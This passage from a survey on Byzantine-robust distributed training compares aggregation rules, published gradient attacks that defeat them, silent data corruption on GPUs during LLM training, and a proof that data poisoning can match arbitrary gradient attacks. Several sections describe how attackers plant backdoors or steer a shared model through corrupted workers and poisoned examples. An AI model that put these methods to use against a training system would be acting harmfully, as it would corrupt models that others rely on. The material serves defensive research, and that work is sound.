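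Karimireddy and colleagues show that some well-known rules can fail in this way without any faulty workers. If honest gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their true average is 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. In another example, half of the training images of handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median, the geometric median and Krum always selected gradients from the two most common classes, so the other eight had no influence on the model. Adding workers does not help, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its average however many samples the server collects.

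Researchers have proposed several partial repairs. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centered clipping, which keeps every message but limits how far each can pull the result. Otsuka and colleagues describe methods that average small groups of messages before applying the robust rule, so that unusual gradients have some influence. Neither approach can determine whether the two values of −3 came from hospitals or from attackers. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) notes that telling honest workers apart from Byzantine workers becomes infeasible when there is no limit on how much honest workers may differ.

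## Does a defence that survives known attacks give the same protection?

Real training may break the assumptions of a proof, so researchers also test their defences. They train a model, usually a small image classifier, while some workers attack, and report how much accuracy it loses. A good result covers only the attacks tested. The inclusion argument applies only when a bound holds for every message, so a test result doesn't extend to a fault that nobody tried, even one that looks milder.

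For example, suppose the server discards every message larger than 5 in size and averages the rest. Five honest workers again send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two workers are faulty.

| The two faulty workers send | The server averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −10 million each | the five honest values | 1.0 |
| −6 each | the five honest values | 1.0 |
| −4.9 each | all seven values | −0.69 |
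| −1 each (a flipped sign) | all seven values | 0.43 |

In the most extreme test, the server handles two messages of −10 million perfectly, but two messages of −4.9 reverse the direction of its update. Two flipped signs, an ordinary malfunction, also do more harm than the messages of −10 million. A worst-case calculation immediately reveals this weakness, because two messages of −5 produce an update of −0.71.

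The most harmful attack found so far gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, and a proof gives an upper bound. For the trimmed mean of these seven values, these bounds are close, at 0.1 and 0.115. For a neural network, the proofs described so far give no upper bound on the loss of accuracy, because they bound the gradient instead.

### One wrong parameter among a million

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) defeated Krum and the geometric median, although both had theoretical support. Both rules rate a gradient by its total distance from the others. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest values typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each. An honest gradient then lies about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the average. A Byzantine gradient that is off by 10 in one parameter and matches the average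 in all the others is just as close, so its distance does not reveal that the one parameter is wrong by a thousand times the usual amount.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with 18 Byzantine workers out of 39 (46%). After 1,000 rounds, accuracy under Krum had fallen by 33%, and the model trained with a version of the geometric median was useless. On MNIST, 27 of 57 workers (47%) attacked only in the first 50 rounds, but 950 rounds later the model had still not recovered under either rule.

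The attack is consistent with the convergence proofs, which show only that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. A neural network's cost function has many such points, and the model can perform badly at some of them. The bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for whole training runs has the same limitation, because it guarantees only a small gradient.

Bulyan, the remedy El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed, works in two stages. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to choose n − 2f gradients. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f chosen values closest to their median. They proved that this keeps each parameter's error on the order of the ordinary differences between honest workers, which is 0.01 in the example instead of 10. However, Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so seven workers can tolerate only one Byzantine worker.

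With 9 Byzantine workers out of 39 (23%), Bulyan was as accurate on both data sets as averaging only the honest gradients. Krum and the geometric median failed on MNIST with a step size of 1 but withstood the same attack with a step size of 0.2, although training was much slower. Testing only at the smaller step size would have made them look safe.

### Small errors in the same direction

Bulyan did well in tests, but about a year later *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) defeated it, along with Krum and the trimmed mean. The attack made small changes to every parameter instead of a large change to one, and the changes were no larger than the ordinary variation among honest workers. The attackers did not have to see anyone else's gradients, because all workers held the same kind of data and the attackers could estimate the average and variation from their own gradients.

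In the CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the 51 workers were corrupt and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation, the typical distance of an honest value from the average. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

| Aggregation rule | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

These drops must be relative to the original accuracy, since 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points. Krum's model therefore ended at about 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

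The plain average, which has no protection, did best. If a fifth of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum uses a single worker's gradient, so when it picks a corrupt one it takes on the whole shift. Bulyan's first stage can discard honest gradients and keep all the corrupt ones, which doubles their share. Baruch and colleagues point out that the plain average is still not a realistic choice, because a single extreme value ruins it.

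They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. With 24% of the workers corrupt, the MNIST model learned to label images with a bright square in one corner as zeros. With either the trimmed mean or Krum as the defence, it did this for every marked image. Its accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point, so a test of overall accuracy alone would have shown almost nothing wrong.

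Small errors can do this much harm because the attackers push in the same direction every round, so the errors add up. Noise from honest workers changes direction from round to round and largely cancels out.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, identified a related weakness in the guarantees. Most of them limit the distance between the server's output and the honest average, but for training to work, the output must also point the same way as that average. Suppose training is nearly finished, and the five honest workers send −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.05 and are as spread out as before. If the two faulty workers send very low values, the trimmed mean keeps −0.15, −0.05 and 0.05 and returns −0.05. The error is 0.1, which the guarantee allows, but the parameter moves the wrong way.

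Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a further requirement, ⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0, meaning the average output must not point away from the true gradient g. They proved that the median can violate it when just under half the workers are Byzantine and every entry of g is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise in each entry. For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ. The entries of g eventually fall below it during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise remains.

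In a CIFAR-10 experiment, 25 workers trained normally until the attack began in the 100th epoch. Training then broke down under the median when 12 Byzantine workers (48%) sent large reversed gradients, and under Krum when 11 (44%) sent small ones. Testing Krum only against large reversed gradients would not have shown whether it could survive small ones.

Krum's problem was an assumption that fails late in training. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee covers the direction of the aggregated gradient, but only while the noise in honest workers' gradients is small compared with the true gradient. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues noted in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that such guarantees may depend on assumptions that real learning problems often do not meet.

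### What past gradients fixed

The attacks of 2019 worked against rules that treat each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues largely stopped them by combining worker momentum with centered clipping. A momentum parameter of 0.9 cuts the variance of the noise in honest workers' updates to about a tenth, which leaves attackers much less variation to hide in.

In their main experiment, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers (20%) were Byzantine in most attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, and 11 (44%) were in the one from *Fall of Empires*. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. With momentum, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack under both of these attacks.

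Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that momentum works with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, provided the workers have the same kind of data and the same workers stay Byzantine. The average squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n)),

where σ² is the variance of the honest noise and T is the number of rounds.

But their proof that centered clipping meets the definition covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, or two out of 25, and the experiments used five and 11. The proof therefore does not extend centered clipping's good results in those experiments to other attacks or faults.

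Later proofs cover workers with different data. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) let Byzantine workers send anything and prove that the gradient shrinks to a floor of 4κζ. κ measures the quality of the aggregation rule, much as in (f, κ)-robustness, and ζ bounds how far honest workers' gradients differ.

They also drop the assumption, shared by most earlier proofs, that the gradient changes at a limited rate everywhere. Many modern cost functions violate it, which can make older robust methods diverge. Their server avoids this by rescaling the combined gradient to a fixed length, so no update can be too large. They tested the method on MNIST against four attacks, with three Byzantine workers out of 20, but the proof also covers other attacks. Like the older proofs, it guarantees a small gradient but does not guarantee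 a good model.

### How much does the attacker's knowledge matter?

Few real attackers would know as much as the worst-case adversary. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the honest gradients and the server's rule by comparing attackers who knew both, one or neither. In their CIFAR-10 tests, 20% of the 50 workers were malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy an AlexNet model lost to the strongest of their attacks.

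| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Lost: attacker knows gradients and rule | Lost: knows only the rule | Lost: knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 35.3 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 |

The attacker's knowledge made almost no difference against the median. It mattered most against Krum, which adopts one worker's gradient, so an attacker gains a lot by fitting a message precisely to that rule. The other rules combine values from several workers, and the honest workers among them limit how much a precisely fitted message can do.

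In the row for Bulyan, the attacker who knew only the rule did less harm than the one who knew neither the rule nor the honest gradients. Extra knowledge cannot weaken an attacker's best attack, but the experiment measures only the attacks the researchers designed, which may be much weaker than the best possible ones. In the same setting, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did only 22.8 points of harm to the trimmed mean, even when the attacker knew the honest gradients. Testing the trimmed mean against that attack alone would have shown half the harm.

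Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, called divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the messages differ most and discards those that stand out along it. On CIFAR-10, an attack that they tailored to it lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting in which each worker's data come from different people, a fully informed attacker cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, whereas attackers who could not see the honest gradients lowered it by at most 12.7 points. Full knowledge can therefore matter greatly when honest workers differ, and a defence that does well on one data set can fail on another.

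Attackers may not even need to cooperate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers malware that infects many devices, each of which then acts alone. Each device has only its own data and the models the server sends out. It uses the changes in the model from round to round to estimate how large a deviation might pass unnoticed.

On CIFAR-10, with 20% of 50 workers malicious, this attack by isolated workers lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 51 points from a starting 80%. An older attack, whose participants pool their information and know the aggregation rule, lowered it by 52. With MultiKrum, the isolated attackers lowered accuracy by 22 points and the older attack by 13. With the median, the isolated attackers lowered it by 26 points and the attack from *PoisonedFL* (2024), in which fake participants keep pushing the model in a consistent direction over many rounds, lowered it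 by 38.

Only one defence, FLTrust, held up consistently. Its server computes a gradient on a small trusted data set and compares the workers' messages with it. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust lost less than ten points to each of the seven attacks that Mouri and colleagues tried on it. They object that the server in federated learning is not allowed to hold any client data, but this matters less in a data centre, where the operator already has the data.

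### Benchmarks with many attacks

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers usually evaluate a defence in isolation and against few attacks, which casts doubt on the results. Its benchmark includes 15 attacks and 17 defences. *ByzFL*, a software library by González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), scores each rule by its worst result over a list of attacks that the user chooses. This is stricter than an average over attacks, but the score covers only the attacks on the list. Adding another attack could lower the score, though not raise it.

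How well a defence performs depends heavily on the attack. In an example from González and colleagues, two attackers and ten honest workers with very different data train a model using a version of the trimmed mean. This rule does well against a strengthened form of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* but poorly against two other attacks.

*LiBRA* (2026) counts how often a rule let in at least one of two attackers during the last ten rounds of each run. Bulyan never did when the attackers flipped labels, but it did in 5 of 90 rounds when they planted a backdoor with a nine-pixel trigger, and in 24 of 90 when the trigger was a single pixel. Krum, which performed worst in the CIFAR-10 test in *A Little Is Enough*, kept the attackers out every time.

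*BackFed* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the median and the trimmed mean, which cope better with a backdoor in one greatly enlarged update than with one that attackers insert gradually over many rounds. None of the robust rules in that benchmark reliably stopped attacks that adapt their trigger during training.

Testing becomes even harder when faulty workers do different things. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a test with 25 workers, in which 12 Byzantine workers split evenly among six attacks. Every rule lost accuracy as the honest workers' data differed more and as the number of Byzantine workers rose from 6 to 12. The even split is only one of 6,188 ways to divide 12 workers among six attacks. An (f, κ)-robust rule has the same error bound for every such split.

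## Do hardware faults in real systems fit the model?

Hardware faults involve no attacker, so they are a fair test of whether ordinary machines ever behave as badly as the Byzantine model allows. The oldest examples come from vehicles similar to the aircraft SIFT was designed to control.

### One fault, several readings

On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for the space shuttle mission STS-124, one of the shuttle's four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the last two began to disagree with each other. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, all four computers were in working order. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent the same data to all of them. The crack weakened some electrical pulses, and because the four receivers differed slightly in sensitivity,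 some registered a pulse that others missed.

Thirty years earlier, SIFT's engineers had described almost the same fault, a degraded pulse that two detectors register differently. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate the shuttle fault, but the shuttle's software for handling disagreements could not cope with it. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides by the Honeywell engineer Driscoll, defines a Byzantine fault as one that "presents different symptoms to different observers". Driscoll also explains why designers dismiss such faults. Halfway through a career, a typical designer has under 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while the requirement may be one failure in a billion hours. A designer who has never seen a fault therefore has only very weak evidence that it is rare enough to meet the requirement.

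Researchers have also produced such faults deliberately, by flipping random bits in a chip's memory. The chip was a controller for TTP/C, a data bus for cars and aircraft on which electronic units take turns to send messages over a shared line. The researchers flipped the bits by exposing the chip to heavy ions from radioactive decay. NASA reports that Byzantine faults caused system failure in several of the many thousands of runs. Usually the damaged chip had sent its messages slightly too early or too late. Units with fast clocks accepted an early message and units with slower clocks rejected it, and the bus then stopped the two groups from communicating with each other. Later versions of the chip have more protection against flipped bits.

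In all these cases, the harm came from different receivers reading the same source differently. Training with a single server mostly avoids that problem. The important questions there are whether a broken chip can send wrong numbers, how wrong they are, and how often it sends them.

### How often chips corrupt training

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's count of six such interruptions in 54 days, which fits that figure because the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in that period. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption would affect training every week or two.

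The newest figures come from ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A detector called AEGIS found 18 corruption incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of production training. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days. Llama 3's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with one incident per 1.9 million at ByteDance, but Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as the training loss becoming NaN ("not a number"), so counting interruptions probably misses most of the corruption.

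Testing chips before use does not solve the problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The usual synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts all looked normal.

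The faults are also intermittent. When Zheng and colleagues reran the computation that had first exposed each faulty GPU, the share of wrong results ranged from 100% on the worst GPU to about one in 100 million. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss spiked in six runs, at different steps, and the other four looked normal.

The defects themselves persist, however. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred. After a reboot, one faulty GPU passed every offline test, but the corruption returned a month later. This persistence fits the proofs that rely on worker momentum, which assume that the same workers are faulty throughout training. A GPU that is wrong in only one round in a thousand still satisfies that assumption, because a Byzantine worker may behave correctly in the other rounds.

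### What a faulty chip returns

A simple check would be enough if faulty chips only returned NaN. Tung and colleagues studied what faulty chips do return by simulating a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates. They fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran 63 small programs, and compared the output with that of a healthy chip. The work took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 600 million wrong values.

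Only 1.01% of these were NaN or infinity. About 51% were zeros, usually because a fault in the control circuits stopped a calculation from running, and the remaining 48% were ordinary-looking numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit, although many fault-injection tools flip only one bit at a time. SIFT's engineers had already given up the assumption that a failed chip behaves like a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Here the underlying fault is a stuck wire, but the resulting errors still follow no simple pattern.

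Faults in real chips are just as varied. Lei and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times on one faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the wrong ones were close to zero, large with the opposite sign, or infinite. These would correspond to the missing reply, the flipped sign and the wild value among the seven workers. Zheng and colleagues found a GPU whose errors were smaller than 0.001, which can easily go unnoticed after later calculations.

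A Byzantine worker could send any of these values, so the worst-case model includes them. A narrower model, such as "one flipped bit", would leave out most of them.

### From one chip to the average

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split each copy of the model across many, both by layer and within layers. Each copy computes a gradient on its own batch of data, and the copies then average their gradients. Each copy therefore counts as one worker, even if it runs on hundreds of GPUs.

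A wrong value can spread through the copy of the model before it reaches the average. For example, a model might have two parameters, w₁ = 2 on GPU A and w₂ = 3 on GPU B. For an input of 1, GPU A computes 2 × 1 = 2 and passes it to GPU B, which computes 3 × 2 = 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂.

| | Gradient for w₁ (GPU A) | Gradient for w₂ (GPU B) |
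|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs work | 3 | 2 |
| GPU A passes on 4 instead of 2 | 21 | 28 |
| GPU A doubles its finished gradient | 6 | 2 |

In the second row, GPU B computes correctly, but its gradient is 14 times too large because it started from a wrong input. If the other six copies are healthy and send 3 and 2, the plain averages are about 5.6 and 5.7. In the third row, the error does not spread, and the average for w₁ is only 3.4. The median of the seven copies would be 3 and 2 in every row.

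Counting GPUs instead of copies of the model would underestimate f. In a job with 16 copies on 512 GPUs each, two defective GPUs are only 0.02% of the total, but they are probably in different copies, which makes 2 of the 16 workers faulty, or 12.5%. At ByteDance's rate, about four of the 8,192 GPUs would turn faulty during a 54-day run. If nobody replaced them, up to four copies would be faulty by the end. These copies would rarely produce errors in the same round, so f = 1 might be enough for a rule that uses only the current gradients. With momentum, the operator should count all four, because a running average keeps an old error for many rounds.

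The Byzantine model assumes a trusted server, but an all-reduce has no separate one. A defective GPU could therefore spoil the sum after every copy had computed its gradient correctly, and no aggregation rule would protect against that. It is unclear how often this happens. Lei and colleagues traced their incidents to computation and memory, and saw none that came from communication.

### Which errors fade and which last

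Ma and colleagues had access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each of these machines and on a healthy one, using software that makes healthy machines agree to the last bit, so any difference came from the fault. After every step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one, so that they could measure the error from a single step without errors accumulating.

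The gradient was off by at most 5.1% of its true length on the worst machine, and by about 1% or less on nine of the 15 machines. Some individual values inside the model had far larger relative errors, in one case a factor of more than a trillion, though a relative error can be that large simply because the true value is almost zero. On the machine with that error, the gradient was never off by more than 1.7%.

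When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the training loss stayed the same as on the healthy machine, but the parameters drifted away from the healthy machine's. This drift doesn't necessarily make the model worse, since training on the same data in a different order also gives different parameters. To check, they fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on one machine near the end of training, and its model scored 0%, against 90.8% for the healthy machine's. Earlier spikes on the same task did no lasting harm because training had time to recover.

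Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on one faulty machine, so no healthy copies diluted the error. Averaging with six healthy copies would cut an error of 5.1% to 0.7%. A robust rule would usually not remove such an error, because a worker's value of 1.05 instead of 1.0 is well within the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Other researchers inject faults because they cannot control where real ones occur. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on one GPU while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, made a measurable difference. Most errors in the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, faded immediately. Errors in the backward pass, which computes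 the gradient, were far worse and could raise the gradient's length from about 2 to 10¹⁹.

The frequency of the faults mattered as much as their size. For one sensitive calculation, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps, and 4.33 with one in 100. With one in 1,000 it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

The usual protection against large gradients is clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Clipping doesn't correct the gradient's direction, so one huge corrupted entry can leave the correct entries close to zero. If the length overflows to infinity, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero and the step is lost. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a job with many copies, an overflow in one copy could therefore lose the step for all of them. They did not test this, but it follows from how a plain average is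 computed. A trimmed mean would drop the bad value before averaging.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied permanent defects, which keep coming back. They simulated faults in the circuits of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns, and replayed these in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model as good as one trained without faults, and defects that struck in at most 1% of steps were harmless. The other runs failed in one of several ways:

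- The loss spiked repeatedly until training could no longer recover.
- The loss settled at a worse level without any spike or NaN.
- The loss looked normal while the parameters drifted.

Even some models with a normal loss did slightly worse on two language tests, which is less reassuring than Ma and colleagues' results.

Where an error occurred predicted the outcome better than whether the training software skipped steps with a NaN loss. Errors in a finished weight gradient, like the one in the third row of the table above, did little, because averaging divided them by 16 and the optimizer's momentum smoothed them. Errors in the forward pass or in the intermediate gradients spread within the copy before averaging, and at high fault rates about 60% of those runs crashed. Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found the forward pass robust, probably because they flipped one bit at a time,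 while the simulated H100 often corrupted whole patches or rows of a matrix.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values in one part of a small language model in 1% of training steps, then measured the largest jump in the loss and the difference that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused large jumps that faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. The model converts queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, so even an extreme error produces shares of a normal size, but assigns them to the wrong words.

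In the backward pass, where the fault occurred in the model mattered less than the size of the gradient. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fifth bit from the right from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. Multiplying the gradient by 2¹⁵ first changes its code to 122, or 01111010, and flipping the same bit then makes it 65,536 times smaller, which does little damage. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the finished gradient by the same factor.

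All the injected faults were in models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and most occurred far more often than faults do in production. Larger models may be more fragile. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an IEEE Micro article based on real faulty hardware, strongly links the damage to training stability and reports NaN values when training larger models.

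### Catching the error or outvoting it

Operators mostly try to detect corruption and then repeat the work. Robust aggregation limits how far a wrong gradient can move the result, without needing to detect the corruption.

| Defence | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the loss for NaN and spikes | almost none | most incidents leave no visible sign |
| Recompute a step when the update looks abnormal | about 1% | misses errors that leave the update looking normal |
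| Check selected calculations | 0.86% in production | covers only those calculations |
| Do every calculation twice | about 100% | price |
| Robust aggregation | a noisier average | keeps errors that look like honest variation |

Altenbernd and colleagues' method tracks the size of the parameter updates and recomputes a step after a sudden jump. Injected faults raised the loss of the 60-million-parameter model from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. However, they switched the faults off during the recomputation, whereas a chip that always makes the same mistake would repeat it.

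Some calculations can be checked with little extra computation. When a GPU multiplies two matrices A and B, it can also multiply A by the row sums of B and compare the result with the row sums of AB. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If the chip had returned 52 instead of 50, the second row of AB would sum to 95 instead of 93, revealing the error.

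In low-precision training, rounding errors can be large enough to hide the checksum difference that a fault causes. Ma and colleagues could not make such checksums work reliably. Lei and colleagues succeeded by adding the sums in higher precision, but 12 of the 18 detections by their system, AEGIS, came from comparing some intermediate results that training already computes twice to save memory. AEGIS missed one faulty GPU, which engineers found in other ways, because the error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

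Full duplication is too expensive for most jobs, so Ma and colleagues suggest adding one extra copy that repeats the work of a different copy in each step. With 16 copies, this would need about 6% more hardware, but it would check each copy only once every 16 steps. ByteDance duplicates work only after something looks wrong. Zheng and colleagues' system divides the copies into two groups, gives both the same data and looks for the first point where the results differ. It has handled 40 incidents, and training usually resumes within an hour.

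Xia and colleagues compared several of these methods on a model with one billion parameters. Corrupting ten values at a time raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 4.04. Checking for NaN did not help. Altenbernd and colleagues' recomputation reduced the rise to 2.49, and Xia and colleagues' own combination of checks removed it almost completely. Their method had an advantage because they designed it for the kind of fault they injected. They measured an overhead of about 12% for the recomputation method, far above the 1% that its inventors report.

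Exact checks can detect smaller errors than any aggregation rule can. Healthy GPUs that run the same calculation in the same order agree to the last bit, so a check can detect an error of even 0.001. Honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ, so a robust aggregation rule has to accept any gradient within that variation. An attacker could evade an exact check by computing correctly whenever it was being checked, and a defective chip can do something similar by accident. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations.

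Robust aggregation is most useful against large errors in calculations that nobody thought to check. The worst-case bound applies as long as at most f copies are wrong and the aggregation runs correctly. Robust aggregation would not find the defective GPU, so the operator would still need another way to keep the number of faulty copies from growing.

None of these studies of faulty chips directly tested whether robust aggregation protects against the faults. Ma and colleagues and Altenbernd and colleagues trained a single copy, so there was nothing to aggregate. Xia and colleagues came closest, because one of their checks compares each worker with the median of the others, but they use the median to raise an alarm and repeat the step, not to aggregate. Tyagi and colleagues used a plain average over 16 copies with one faulty GPU. A direct test would replace that average with a trimmed mean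 and rerun the forward-pass faults, which crashed many of their runs.

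## Is an arbitrary adversary much more dangerous than poisoned data?

A worker with poisoned data still computes its gradient correctly, but on the wrong data. A Byzantine worker can also send messages that no data would produce. The inclusion argument shows that the Byzantine worker can do at least as much harm, but not how much more. If the difference is small, designers give up little by assuming a Byzantine adversary.

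### Too few attackers to matter?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that the attackers researchers usually tested, who controlled 20% to 50% of the workers, were unrealistic for federated learning on phones. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, had about a billion installations, so even 25% would be 250 million phones. At the paper's assumed price of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An insider at the app's maker might reach as many phones more cheaply, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

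They assumed instead that an attacker could break into at most 0.01% of the phones and send arbitrary updates from them, or alter the data on at most 0.1%, since altering data takes less access. These limits came from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attacks.

Under these limits, even the plain average seemed to hold up. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with arbitrary updates. On Purchase, a data set of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with poisoned data and to 76.4% with arbitrary updates.

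However, the plain average is less safe than the accuracy figures suggest, because Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached in any round. They note that one arbitrary update stops all further learning under the plain average, so the score mostly reflects how far training got before a compromised phone first took part. In their simulation of 34,000 users, with 50 taking part at a time, a compromised phone takes part in about one round in 200. With 5,000 phones per round, the upper end they give for production systems, that would rise to about 39% of rounds.

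Their case for defences that need little computation is stronger. Norm bounding, which clips the updates before averaging them, takes barely more computation than plain averaging. With up to 1% of the phones compromised, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, whether the server used norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. Limiting how many examples each phone could use made data poisoning nearly harmless on two of the three data sets, even with plain averaging.

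These estimates concern people who attack phones. In a data centre with 16 copies of a model, one defective GPU makes 6% of the workers faulty without any attack. So the objection does not show that faulty workers are always too rare to matter, but it does raise the question of whether arbitrary messages are worse than bad data when equally many workers are faulty. Shejwalkar and colleagues give one reason to think they are. The gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so a worker that computes it correctly cannot report 100, whatever its data.

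### Turning a gradient attack into data

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that, in certain personalised learning systems, an attacker who can only supply data can bring the shared model to the same state as one who sends arbitrary gradients. This answers the objection that an arbitrary adversary is unrealistic.

In personalised learning, each user has a model of their own, and a shared global model ties these models together. A phone keyboard might learn its owner's phrases this way while still benefiting from other people's typing. Training minimises

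Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ · Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

where θₙ is user n's own model, Lₙ is its cost on that user's data, ρ is the global model, and λ sets how strongly the models pull on each other. In each round, user n sends 2λ(ρ − θₙ), the gradient of the last term for that user, and the server adds up these messages to update ρ.

In an example with one parameter, six honest users have so much data that their own models stay at 1. An attacker is the seventh user and wants the global model to be −1, with λ = 1. The theorem converts a gradient attack into data in two steps:

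1. When the global model is at −1, each honest user sends 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4. The attacker has to send 24 in every round to keep it there. A user whose own model was −13 would honestly send 2 × (−1 + 13) = 24, so the attacker can adopt that model instead of making up messages.
2. The attacker then supplies the data that such a user would have, for example many inputs of 1 with the answer −13. Given enough of them, training brings the attacker's own model close to −13. The attacker's device follows the procedure correctly from then on, and the global model ends up near −1.

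In linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, in this case an input of 24 with the answer −313. An example this extreme is easy to spot when there are many users, but the attacker can replace it with many ordinary-looking ones. In a test on MNIST, an attacker who wanted a model that labelled every digit wrongly took over the global model with 2,000 poisoned images, although the honest users had 60,000 images between them.

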